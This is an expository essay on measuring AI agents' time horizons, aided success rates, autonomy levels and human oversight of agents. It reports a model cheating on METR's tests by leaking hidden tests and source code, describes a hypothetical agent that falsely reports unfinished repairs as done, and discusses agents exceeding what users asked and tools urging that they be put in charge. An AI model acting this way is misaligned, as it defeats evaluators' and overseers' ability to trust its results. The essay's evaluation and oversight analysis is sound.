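OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and a fitted curve is mostly guesswork beyond the longest tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure is therefore probably the latest one worth relying on, and only as a rough estimate.

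The values also depend on the version of the test. In January, METR (2026) changed its tasks and software and re-estimated the values for 14 models. The new figures generally stayed within the old margins of error, but comparing an old figure for one model with a new figure for another is unreliable.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If five people try a task and two give up, the average of the other three makes the task look easier than it was. Taking the failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the horizons' doubling time changed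 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and possibly less since 2024. We therefore know how fast horizons are growing better than we know how far any one model gets.

Even steady doubling doesn't mean that each step is equally hard. Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

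METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work at any job. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields have grown similarly but from very different levels. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole of the work instead of running an automatic check. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows it may need much less time, perhaps twenty minutes for a "two-hour" task.

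### What to do with a run that cheated

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

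| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for predicting what work the agent will deliver, since a customer who asked for a working program doesn't have one if the agent cheated. But an agent that steals an answer might have been able to find it honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the upper end of the curve. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits Sol with solving tasks when it found holes in a test instead.

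METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, it believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could close the loopholes, state the rules more plainly and run the tasks again. Until someone does that, Sol's horizon is unknown, even though nobody helped it during the test.

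### Forty tasks and two success rates

In ordinary work, people do help. Suppose a software company gives an agent 40 faults to fix. An engineer checks every repair, and if one is wrong, she sends one correction and lets the agent try again. Half the faults are short jobs and half are long:

| Result | Short jobs | Long jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Solved after one correction | 1 | 7 | 8 |
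| Failed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Unaided success rate** | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| **Aided success rate** | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The company can truthfully say that the agent succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, depending on whether it includes the eight repairs that needed one remark. The 70% figure counts those eight as failures, along with the four that never worked. It also combines the short jobs, which the agent can nearly do alone, with the long ones, which it usually can't. Because there were only 40 tasks, the unaided rate over all the company's faults could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82%, if the tasks were a random sample of those faults.

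The aided rate of 90% doesn't show how much the engineer contributed. She had to check all 40 repairs because nobody could tell beforehand which ones were wrong, and at ten minutes each that takes nearly seven hours. She might have told the machine only that the program still crashed, or she might have named the faulty line, in which case she had done the hardest part herself. If she could send as many corrections as she liked, she could dictate every repair, and any machine that could copy her instructions would reach an aided rate of 100%.

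The machine might also have solved some of the eight on a second try without her. To find out, the company can rerun the 12 unsolved tasks from the beginning without correction. If three succeed, a second try alone raises the rate from 70% to 77.5%, and her corrections account for roughly the other 12.5 points. Even that second try isn't quite unaided, because someone had to know which 12 tasks to repeat.

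The company should therefore publish both rates and keep the text of the corrections.

### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies have begun to keep logs like this on their own researchers' work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the invented log, the figure for long jobs was 7 out of 16.

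These statements are compatible because the definition includes human direction, so an agent can count as an intern even if a supervisor often steps in. But the claim is about aided work, not an agent working alone for days. People at OpenAI still decided which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Unaided agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for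 building research infrastructure.

Because these rates differ so much, the average depends heavily on which tasks people hand over. At 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding, agents given 50 tasks of each kind will complete 52% of them. If researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over 75 monitoring tasks and 25 coding tasks, the rate rises to 65.5% although the agents are no better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same warning about its own figures. Researchers who come to trust agents more could also hand over harder work, which would hide an improvement. A fixed set of tasks, like METR's, avoids this problem but is less realistic.

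Judging the outcome of real work is also harder than running a test program. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the agent misses some of those mistakes, the reported success rates are too high.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these company figures with METR's and concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

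Naam is right that nobody should use the four-hour figure to predict what an agent will do in an office. But part of the gap arises because METR times outsiders, while a company's own researchers already know the project. Naam acknowledges this and says others had estimated the difference at up to ten times. He finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the company figures and horizons extrapolated for newer models. Those extrapolations go beyond what METR has reliably measured, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a large part of it probably comes from what METR's tasks leave out, such as unclear requests and work that software can't grade.

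### Who "led" the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models lead. By this index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it.

A rater that always favours Claude by the same amount would inflate the level but couldn't by itself produce so steep a rise. The rise is therefore better evidence than the 26%, provided that the ratings and kinds of work stayed comparable.

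Anthropic's index and the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) use "led" differently. The survey grades research from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where AI does. At level 2, AI does substantial parts of the work, but people verify the results and decide whether to continue. At level 3, which the survey calls AI-led, people no longer have to routinely check each important step. The survey places current systems at level 2, including those that can go from an idea to a written paper. Anthropic's "led" allows for supervision, so 26% on its index doesn't mean that a quarter of its research has reached level 3.

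METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Staff told METR that research progressed mainly with help from AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. That speed-up reflects what people and machines achieved together. A company could double its speed with assistants that never finish a project alone, so the estimate can't confirm the 26%.

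Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep that evidence from speeding up other developers.

### When the original researchers judged the results

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

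If Kirgis and colleagues had checked only whether the code ran, they might have recorded two successes. Writing and running experiments is a different ability from getting a result that a specialist will accept. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since July. The original researchers may also have preferred their own approach, but they knew the questions better than anyone else, and an automatic check could not have replaced them.

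A larger effort by METR supports the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, some of the models' other abilities kept growing exponentially.

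One reason for the difference may be how developers train models. They can automatically reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests or a valid proof, but it is harder to reward one for choosing a good research question. Anyone who extends the time-horizon curve to all intellectual work assumes that progress on the first kind of task carries over to the second. These results give some reason to doubt that assumption, though they don't show that the gap will last. Infobae reports that researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with identifying key insights while they worked together.

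### Why the scores don't predict teamwork

Unaided success is good evidence that a machine has ability of its own. If an agent finishes a task that takes a skilled engineer half a day, with nobody steering it and a program checking the result by rules fixed in advance, the solution can't have come from the operator or from a generous reading of the output. Engineers built the model and the harness, but they didn't solve that task. METR's results contain many successes like this, so the machine clearly contributes something to such work.

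Failure is weaker evidence than success. Cherep and colleagues take from animal research the lesson that failing to detect an ability does not prove it is absent. An animal may fail because it was given the wrong test, and an agent may fail because its harness lost its notes.

The software company can't tell from either result how well an agent will work with its engineers, just as the chatbots' solo scores in the medical trial didn't show how little they would help the public. Nobody reads an agent's explanations during METR's runs, so bad explanations don't lower its score.

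Suppose the company tries a second agent on the same 40 faults, and it also solves 28 of them unaided. When the first agent fails, it reports which tests still fail and what it tried, so the engineer can correct eight of its repairs with one remark each. The second agent reports every repair as finished. Given the same time for checking, the engineer finds and corrects only three of its 12 bad repairs. Together they solve 31 of the 40 faults, or 77.5%, and send nine faulty repairs to customers. Because both agents score 70% alone, the company has to try each of them with the engineer to learn which one it wants.

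## Set how much the machine may do without a person

Once the software company has chosen an agent, it has to decide how often the agent must stop and ask the engineer. The agent's 70% score doesn't settle this, because the company could let the same model install repairs all night or make it wait for the engineer before changing a single line.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. (Feng here is Kevin Feng of the University of Washington, not Tony Feng, the mathematician who worked on Aletheia.) A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day with nobody watching.

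According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from 0 to 5 grades autonomy by how the agent performs tasks, while Feng and colleagues' scale grades it by what is left for the user to do.

### Paying invoices at five levels

Suppose a building firm receives 1,000 invoices a month. Some are duplicates, some charge for goods that never arrived, and occasionally a fraudster sends one with a real supplier's name and his own bank account. The firm has an agent that can read invoices, compare them with orders and make payments. Its bookkeeper could work with this agent at any of the five levels:

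| Level | Bookkeeper's role | How the invoices get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She decides what to pay and when. The agent reads an invoice or fills in a form only when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the pile. She keeps the disputed invoices, and she can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the payments, but asks for her knowledge and preferences, such as how long a supplier can wait. She can request changes but may not be able to take over |
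| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or a payment meets a condition she has set, such as a new bank account |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything. She can read its log and switch it off, but can't do anything else |

At level 3 the agent might ask her how to handle a late delivery. At level 4 it would propose a 10% deduction and ask her to confirm. This matters because people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before making their own. At level 5 she can't stop individual payments, only switch off the agent, which prevents future payments but doesn't reverse past ones.

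The firm can use different levels for different tasks. It could let the agent pay the electricity bill at level 5 and handle new suppliers at level 2.

### Certificates for autonomy

A customer can't easily tell at what level someone else's agent will operate. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A developer who later gave the invoice agent a tool for changing suppliers' bank details would have to renew the certificate.

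Certificates are still a proposal, but researchers already use the levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required at least level 2 for the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in, which leaves much for an outside examiner to assess.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent alone, then give it more help in each round until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. But an agent may fail alone because it is waiting for permission or because it can't read an invoice, and only the waiting reflects a design decision. So testers would need to examine their logs of the help they gave, as well as the round in which the agent passed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes reading the code that runs the agent instead, which is cheaper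 and avoids the risks of running it. But code alone doesn't show how the agent and its user will interact.

A low level on a certificate wouldn't guarantee safety either. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a simple approval first. If the user readily gives that approval, the two are similarly risky. So the risk depends a great deal on what approvers do.

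### What people lose by watching

A *human in the loop* arrangement requires a person to approve, correct or complete what the machine does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases.

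The operators also get worse at handling those cases. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails, just when the job requires more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the plant is doing then. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant's behavior. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

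Watching is hard too. Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the firm installed a computer because it judges better than people, the operators can't reliably tell which of its judgements to reject, which is why Bainbridge called the human monitor's task "impossible".

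The bookkeeper used to enter every invoice herself, so she would notice if a supplier who always charges by the day suddenly charged by the hour. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's payments, might not. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The firm could similarly give the bookkeeper 50 random invoices a month to decide on before she sees the agent's answers. Comparing her decisions with the agent's would also test the agent.

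*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening with AI agents. The overseer has to follow plans, tool calls and long reasoning that appear faster than she can read them, while doing her own work. Some programmers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

Much of their evidence about lost skills comes from older automation and from people using chatbots, so nobody yet knows how quickly people lose skills when they oversee agents. Some office work also leaves more time to fix a problem than an overheating reactor does. An invoice, for example, can usually wait until the bookkeeper has worked out what went wrong.

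### Approving without looking

People who see the same kind of request all day often start approving it without reading it, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

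Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had stopped six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If they had reviewed everything the check let through and behaved the same way, the combined rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

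Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and people with something to lose may take more care. The fall during sessions is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another left the decisions to an automatic review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things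 and reading private data.

The standing rules stopped a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the other methods did, about 20 percentage points less than asking people to approve each action and about 14 points less than the automatic review. Most people had chosen "ask", the setting in 114 of the 140 rules, and then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules.

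So people who judged every action did at least as well as the automatic review here, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than the automatic check. People who judge 18 actions in a day have little time to tire, and it is easier to judge whether an agent should send an email than whether a line of code is dangerous. The experiments differed in other ways too, but these two differences are reasons to ask people fewer and clearer questions.

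Many requests for approval are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything inside the script. A bookkeeper learns much less from "Approve payment 4417?" than from "Pay $8,200 to a supplier whose bank account changed yesterday?"

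Software can also misread approvals from a tired user. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to an agent's requests for approval. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't start asking less often just because its user has quickly approved forty requests. Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A fraudster might send a firm a month of odd but harmless invoices before the one he wants it to pay.

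### How much freedom people give an agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured how long the agent worked without interruption, calling each such stretch a turn. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but a few people left the agent alone for much longer than before. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had arrived.

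People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

It makes sense that people trusted the agent more and also interrupted it more. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop a bad command only by interrupting. The bookkeeper would make the same change if she stopped signing each payment and instead watched the list of payments, ready to pause them.

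There are other possible reasons for these figures. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have looked cautious only because they hadn't changed the settings. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. We also don't know whether the experienced users caught more of the agent's mistakes.

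Claude Code also limited how much it did without a person. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although Anthropic admits that these stops may not have come at the right moments.

The lengths of these turns can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, because the horizons are based on how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, and only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, but this doesn't show that people used only about a seventh of what the model could do. If an agent finishes a five-hour task in 40 minutes and a faster version needs only 20, the second turn is half as long, although both agents did the same amount of work alone. METR's tests also differ from these turns in that nobody interrupts the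 agent. To compare the two, someone would have to estimate how long the work in each turn would have taken a person.

### Where to put the person

The building firm can decide whether the bookkeeper should review a type of payment by estimating what her review would save and what it would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments she would stop, and *L* the loss from each one that goes through. Let *f* be the share of correct payments she would wrongly stop, *B* the cost of each such delay, and *r* the cost of her time. Her review is worthwhile if:

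*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *r*

Suppose 1% of a firm's payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs the firm $2,000, and a reviewer stops half of them. Reviewing a payment then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10 on average. If she also wrongly stops 2% of the correct payments, at $50 each, and her time costs $3 per payment, a review costs $3 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $50 = $3.99 on average. This is less than the $10 it saves, so she should review these payments.

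If the bank can recover all but $200 of each wrong payment, the review saves only $1 and isn't worth doing. It also saves only $1 if fatigue means that the reviewer stops 5% of wrong payments instead of half, even when the full $2,000 is at stake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible, so a person could in principle concentrate on a small number of cases. But Anthropic used Claude to make that estimate from limited context, and a harmful but reversible action still does damage if nobody notices it. An average is also a poor guide when one mistake could bankrupt the firm. It would be safer to give the agent an account that never holds enough money for that to happen.

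When a failure can do serious harm within seconds, a person can't respond in time. Bainbridge thought such a process needed a reliable automatic response, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build it. Sometimes the process can be slowed down instead. If the firm holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, the bookkeeper has a day to cancel it.

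An approver who judges worse than the machine can make the results worse. Suppose the agent makes the right decision on 970 of the 1,000 invoices, or 97%. The bookkeeper reviews them all and corrects 10 of its 30 mistakes, but wrongly overturns 40 of its right decisions. The firm now gets 970 + 10 − 40 = 940 right, or 94%, and has also paid for her time. The same thing happened in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

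Now suppose she decides only the 100 invoices that the agent marks as uncertain. The agent would have got 80 of these right, but she gets 90 right, because she can phone the site to ask whether the bricks arrived. The total is 970 − 80 + 90 = 980, or 98%. Her judgement now helps because the firm uses it where she knows something the agent doesn't.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple arrangement in which the software first blocks anything that is always forbidden, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. For the firm, this could mean never paying an account on a fraud list, always paying the usual electricity bill, and asking the bookkeeper about everything else.

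This works only if the software sorts the invoices well. An agent that is confidently wrong won't mark its mistakes as uncertain, and a clever fraudster will make his invoice look like the electricity bill. The bookkeeper's 50 random invoices should therefore include some that the agent would have paid without asking. If she finds no serious mistakes among them for several months, the firm can let the agent pay a little more without asking. If the agent's maker changes the model, she should go back to checking more invoices.

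## Decide whether general AI should be built to be autonomous

The building firm can give its agent a little more freedom each month and withdraw it after a bad month. Several companies are trying to create *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They have a bigger decision to make about whether such a machine should work without people watching it, and whether it should ever choose its own goals.

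### Whether autonomy is part of the definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By this definition, a machine that does every job superbly but waits for a person's approval at each step isn't AGI, and anyone who objects to autonomous machines has to object to AGI itself.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sorts systems into levels by performance and generality, and grades autonomy separately. A system is a "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the autonomy grade describes how people and the system work together and isn't a condition for reaching any level.

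Suppose two companies run identical copies of a very capable model, and only one makes its copy wait for approval. The company that doesn't require approval may have AGI by the Charter's definition, while the other may not. Morris and colleagues would give both copies the same level, because they rate systems by what they could do, not by how they are deployed. They also think a general system must know when to ask a person for help, so stopping to ask could count against a machine under the Charter's definition and in its favour under theirs.

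OpenAI doesn't always include autonomy in the definition of AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but mentions only users' autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, proposes comparing machines with people across a list of cognitive abilities.

At the other extreme, the computer scientist Ali Minai, in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. Under this definition, a machine that only served other people's purposes would lack general intelligence, however much it could do.

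We can't decide what to build from any of these definitions. If we accept Minai's, we need another name for a machine that does everything people can do but only serves them, and we can still ask whether to build one. The question also stays open if we define intelligence as success across many kinds of task.

### Working unsupervised and choosing one's own goals

People who argue about autonomy often mean different things by it. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig points out that engineers usually mean operating without human guidance, while philosophers usually mean deciding for oneself what one's goal will be. Someone can have either kind of freedom without the other:

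| | People check the work | Nobody checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Others set the final goals** | A chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk | An agent that rewrites a program overnight |
| **It sets its own final goals** | A teenager with strict parents | An adult who lives alone |

No current AI system clearly belongs in the bottom row. OpenAI seems to be aiming for the top right. It is trying to automate research, but it writes in *Built for broad benefit* that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing".

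The rows are harder to keep apart when a goal is vague. If a company tells an agent to book a flight to Oslo on Tuesday, the agent has little to decide about the purpose of its work. If the company tells it to make the firm a good employer and doesn't check for a year, the agent has to decide what that means. The agent then chooses most of what the goal means in practice, even though the company set it. People who want to keep control of final goals therefore need to check how a machine interprets them, which takes some supervision.

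### Saving labour

The simplest argument for autonomy is that a machine that needs constant direction saves little labour. If a robot in a care home does eight hours of work but a nurse spends six hours telling it what to do, the home saves only two hours of labour. Minai writes that a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would be "worse than useless" if it kept making bad choices and needed constant instruction or approval.

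This is a good reason to let machines work unsupervised, but Minai thinks the waiter also needs to be motivated to pursue goals it has generated itself. That's true for small goals, such as refilling an empty glass without being told. But the waiter can do its job without being able to decide whether restaurants are worth running, so the labour argument doesn't support letting machines choose their final goals.

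In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people tend to replace them, and that workers whom employers no longer need lose bargaining power and eventually political influence. He thinks people still have something to offer when machines do things people can't. He imagines that if Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody in Greece had a job making those. He thinks researchers, businesses and governments all have too strong an incentive to automate existing work.

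Supervision wouldn't necessarily protect workers, though. If one clerk with a chatbot can answer as many letters as ten clerks used to, the other nine may lose their jobs even if she approves every letter. But an autonomous agent that watches the sky all night for exploding stars may replace nobody, because nobody was ever paid to do that. Brynjolfsson argues mainly against imitating people, so autonomy matters to his argument only where it makes replacing them easier. A document published by METR describes the effects of AGI on employment and wages as contested, and suggests that they depend on how fast the technology improves, how quickly firms adopt it and what regulators allow.

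A machine that nobody supervises may still depend on people's work. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, pointed out that automatic translation services needed new examples from human translators every day, because slang and current events keep changing. The services seemed to work without people only because users never saw the translators, who were not paid for their examples.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

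Some people hoped to get most of the benefits of AGI without building agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool that only displayed its results would have no reason to trick anyone.

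The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents because they are faster and because agents will become more intelligent. The argument about speed depends on how much of the time a person takes up. If *h* is the share of the total time that goes on the person's part, then however fast the machine becomes:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ *h*

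If a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, a better machine can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that removes the person doesn't have this limit. Gwern adds that people want results more than advice, as when drivers use Google Maps because they want to reach their destination.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,000 oven settings at which an alloy melts. If it can choose its tests, it can start at setting 500 and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only ten tests. If it is instead given the results of ten tests at random settings, about 170 settings will still be possible on average.

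Gwern is right about the value of choosing, but a system can choose experiments without carrying them out. A chemist can ask a tool which setting to test next, run the test, and type in the result. This is slower, but the tool learns just as much from each test. Language models also gained much of their ability by learning to predict text people had already written, which doesn't require acting on the world.

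The speed argument is strongest where seconds matter and mistakes do little harm. The building firm's bookkeeper can hold an unusual payment for a day without losing business to a faster rival. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the change but expects the pressure to continue. So far the market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, also says that companies build agents because their customers want them. It adds that developers can't make AIs docile tools just by wanting to, because training AIs to be effective tends to make them more driven.

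Competition will probably lead companies to build agents, but that doesn't make it a good idea. Factories once competed by employing children, until laws stopped all of them. If Gwern is right about the competitive pressure, a company that refuses to build agents will lose customers to one that does, so people who want fewer agents need rules that bind every company.

### Whether advice remains only advice

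A tool can affect the world through the people who follow its advice. Gwern describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of their navigation app. If thousands of them turn into the same side street because the app predicted it would be clear, the app has changed the traffic without steering any cars. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes another way advice can lead to action. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the tool itself may be the most useful resource available, so it may recommend that they put it in charge.

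In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for avoiding these problems. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals, and think dangerous agency needs all three. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence without goals and almost no ability to act. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it would report only the probability that *Y* is true given *X*.

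Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to judge whether statements are true, not to learn to talk like a person. A language model trained on many texts containing "AI will never surpass humans" may repeat it. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and would estimate separately whether it was true. The researchers believe this would make the system more honest, since it wouldn't imitate people who lie or have something to gain.

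But a forecast can change what happens. Suppose everybody trusts the Scientist AI, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail this week. If it predicts failure, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. If it predicts survival, they won't, and the bank will survive. Either forecast would come true, so a system trained only to be accurate could give either one, and its answer would determine whether the bank fails.

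Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. This gives one answer, perhaps a 2% chance of failure. Customers may still react to that answer, but the system won't have picked it for their reaction. So the system can influence people without using them to pursue a goal, which seems the right place to draw the line between a tool and an agent. The disadvantage of answering this way is that the 2% may no longer be correct once people have read it.

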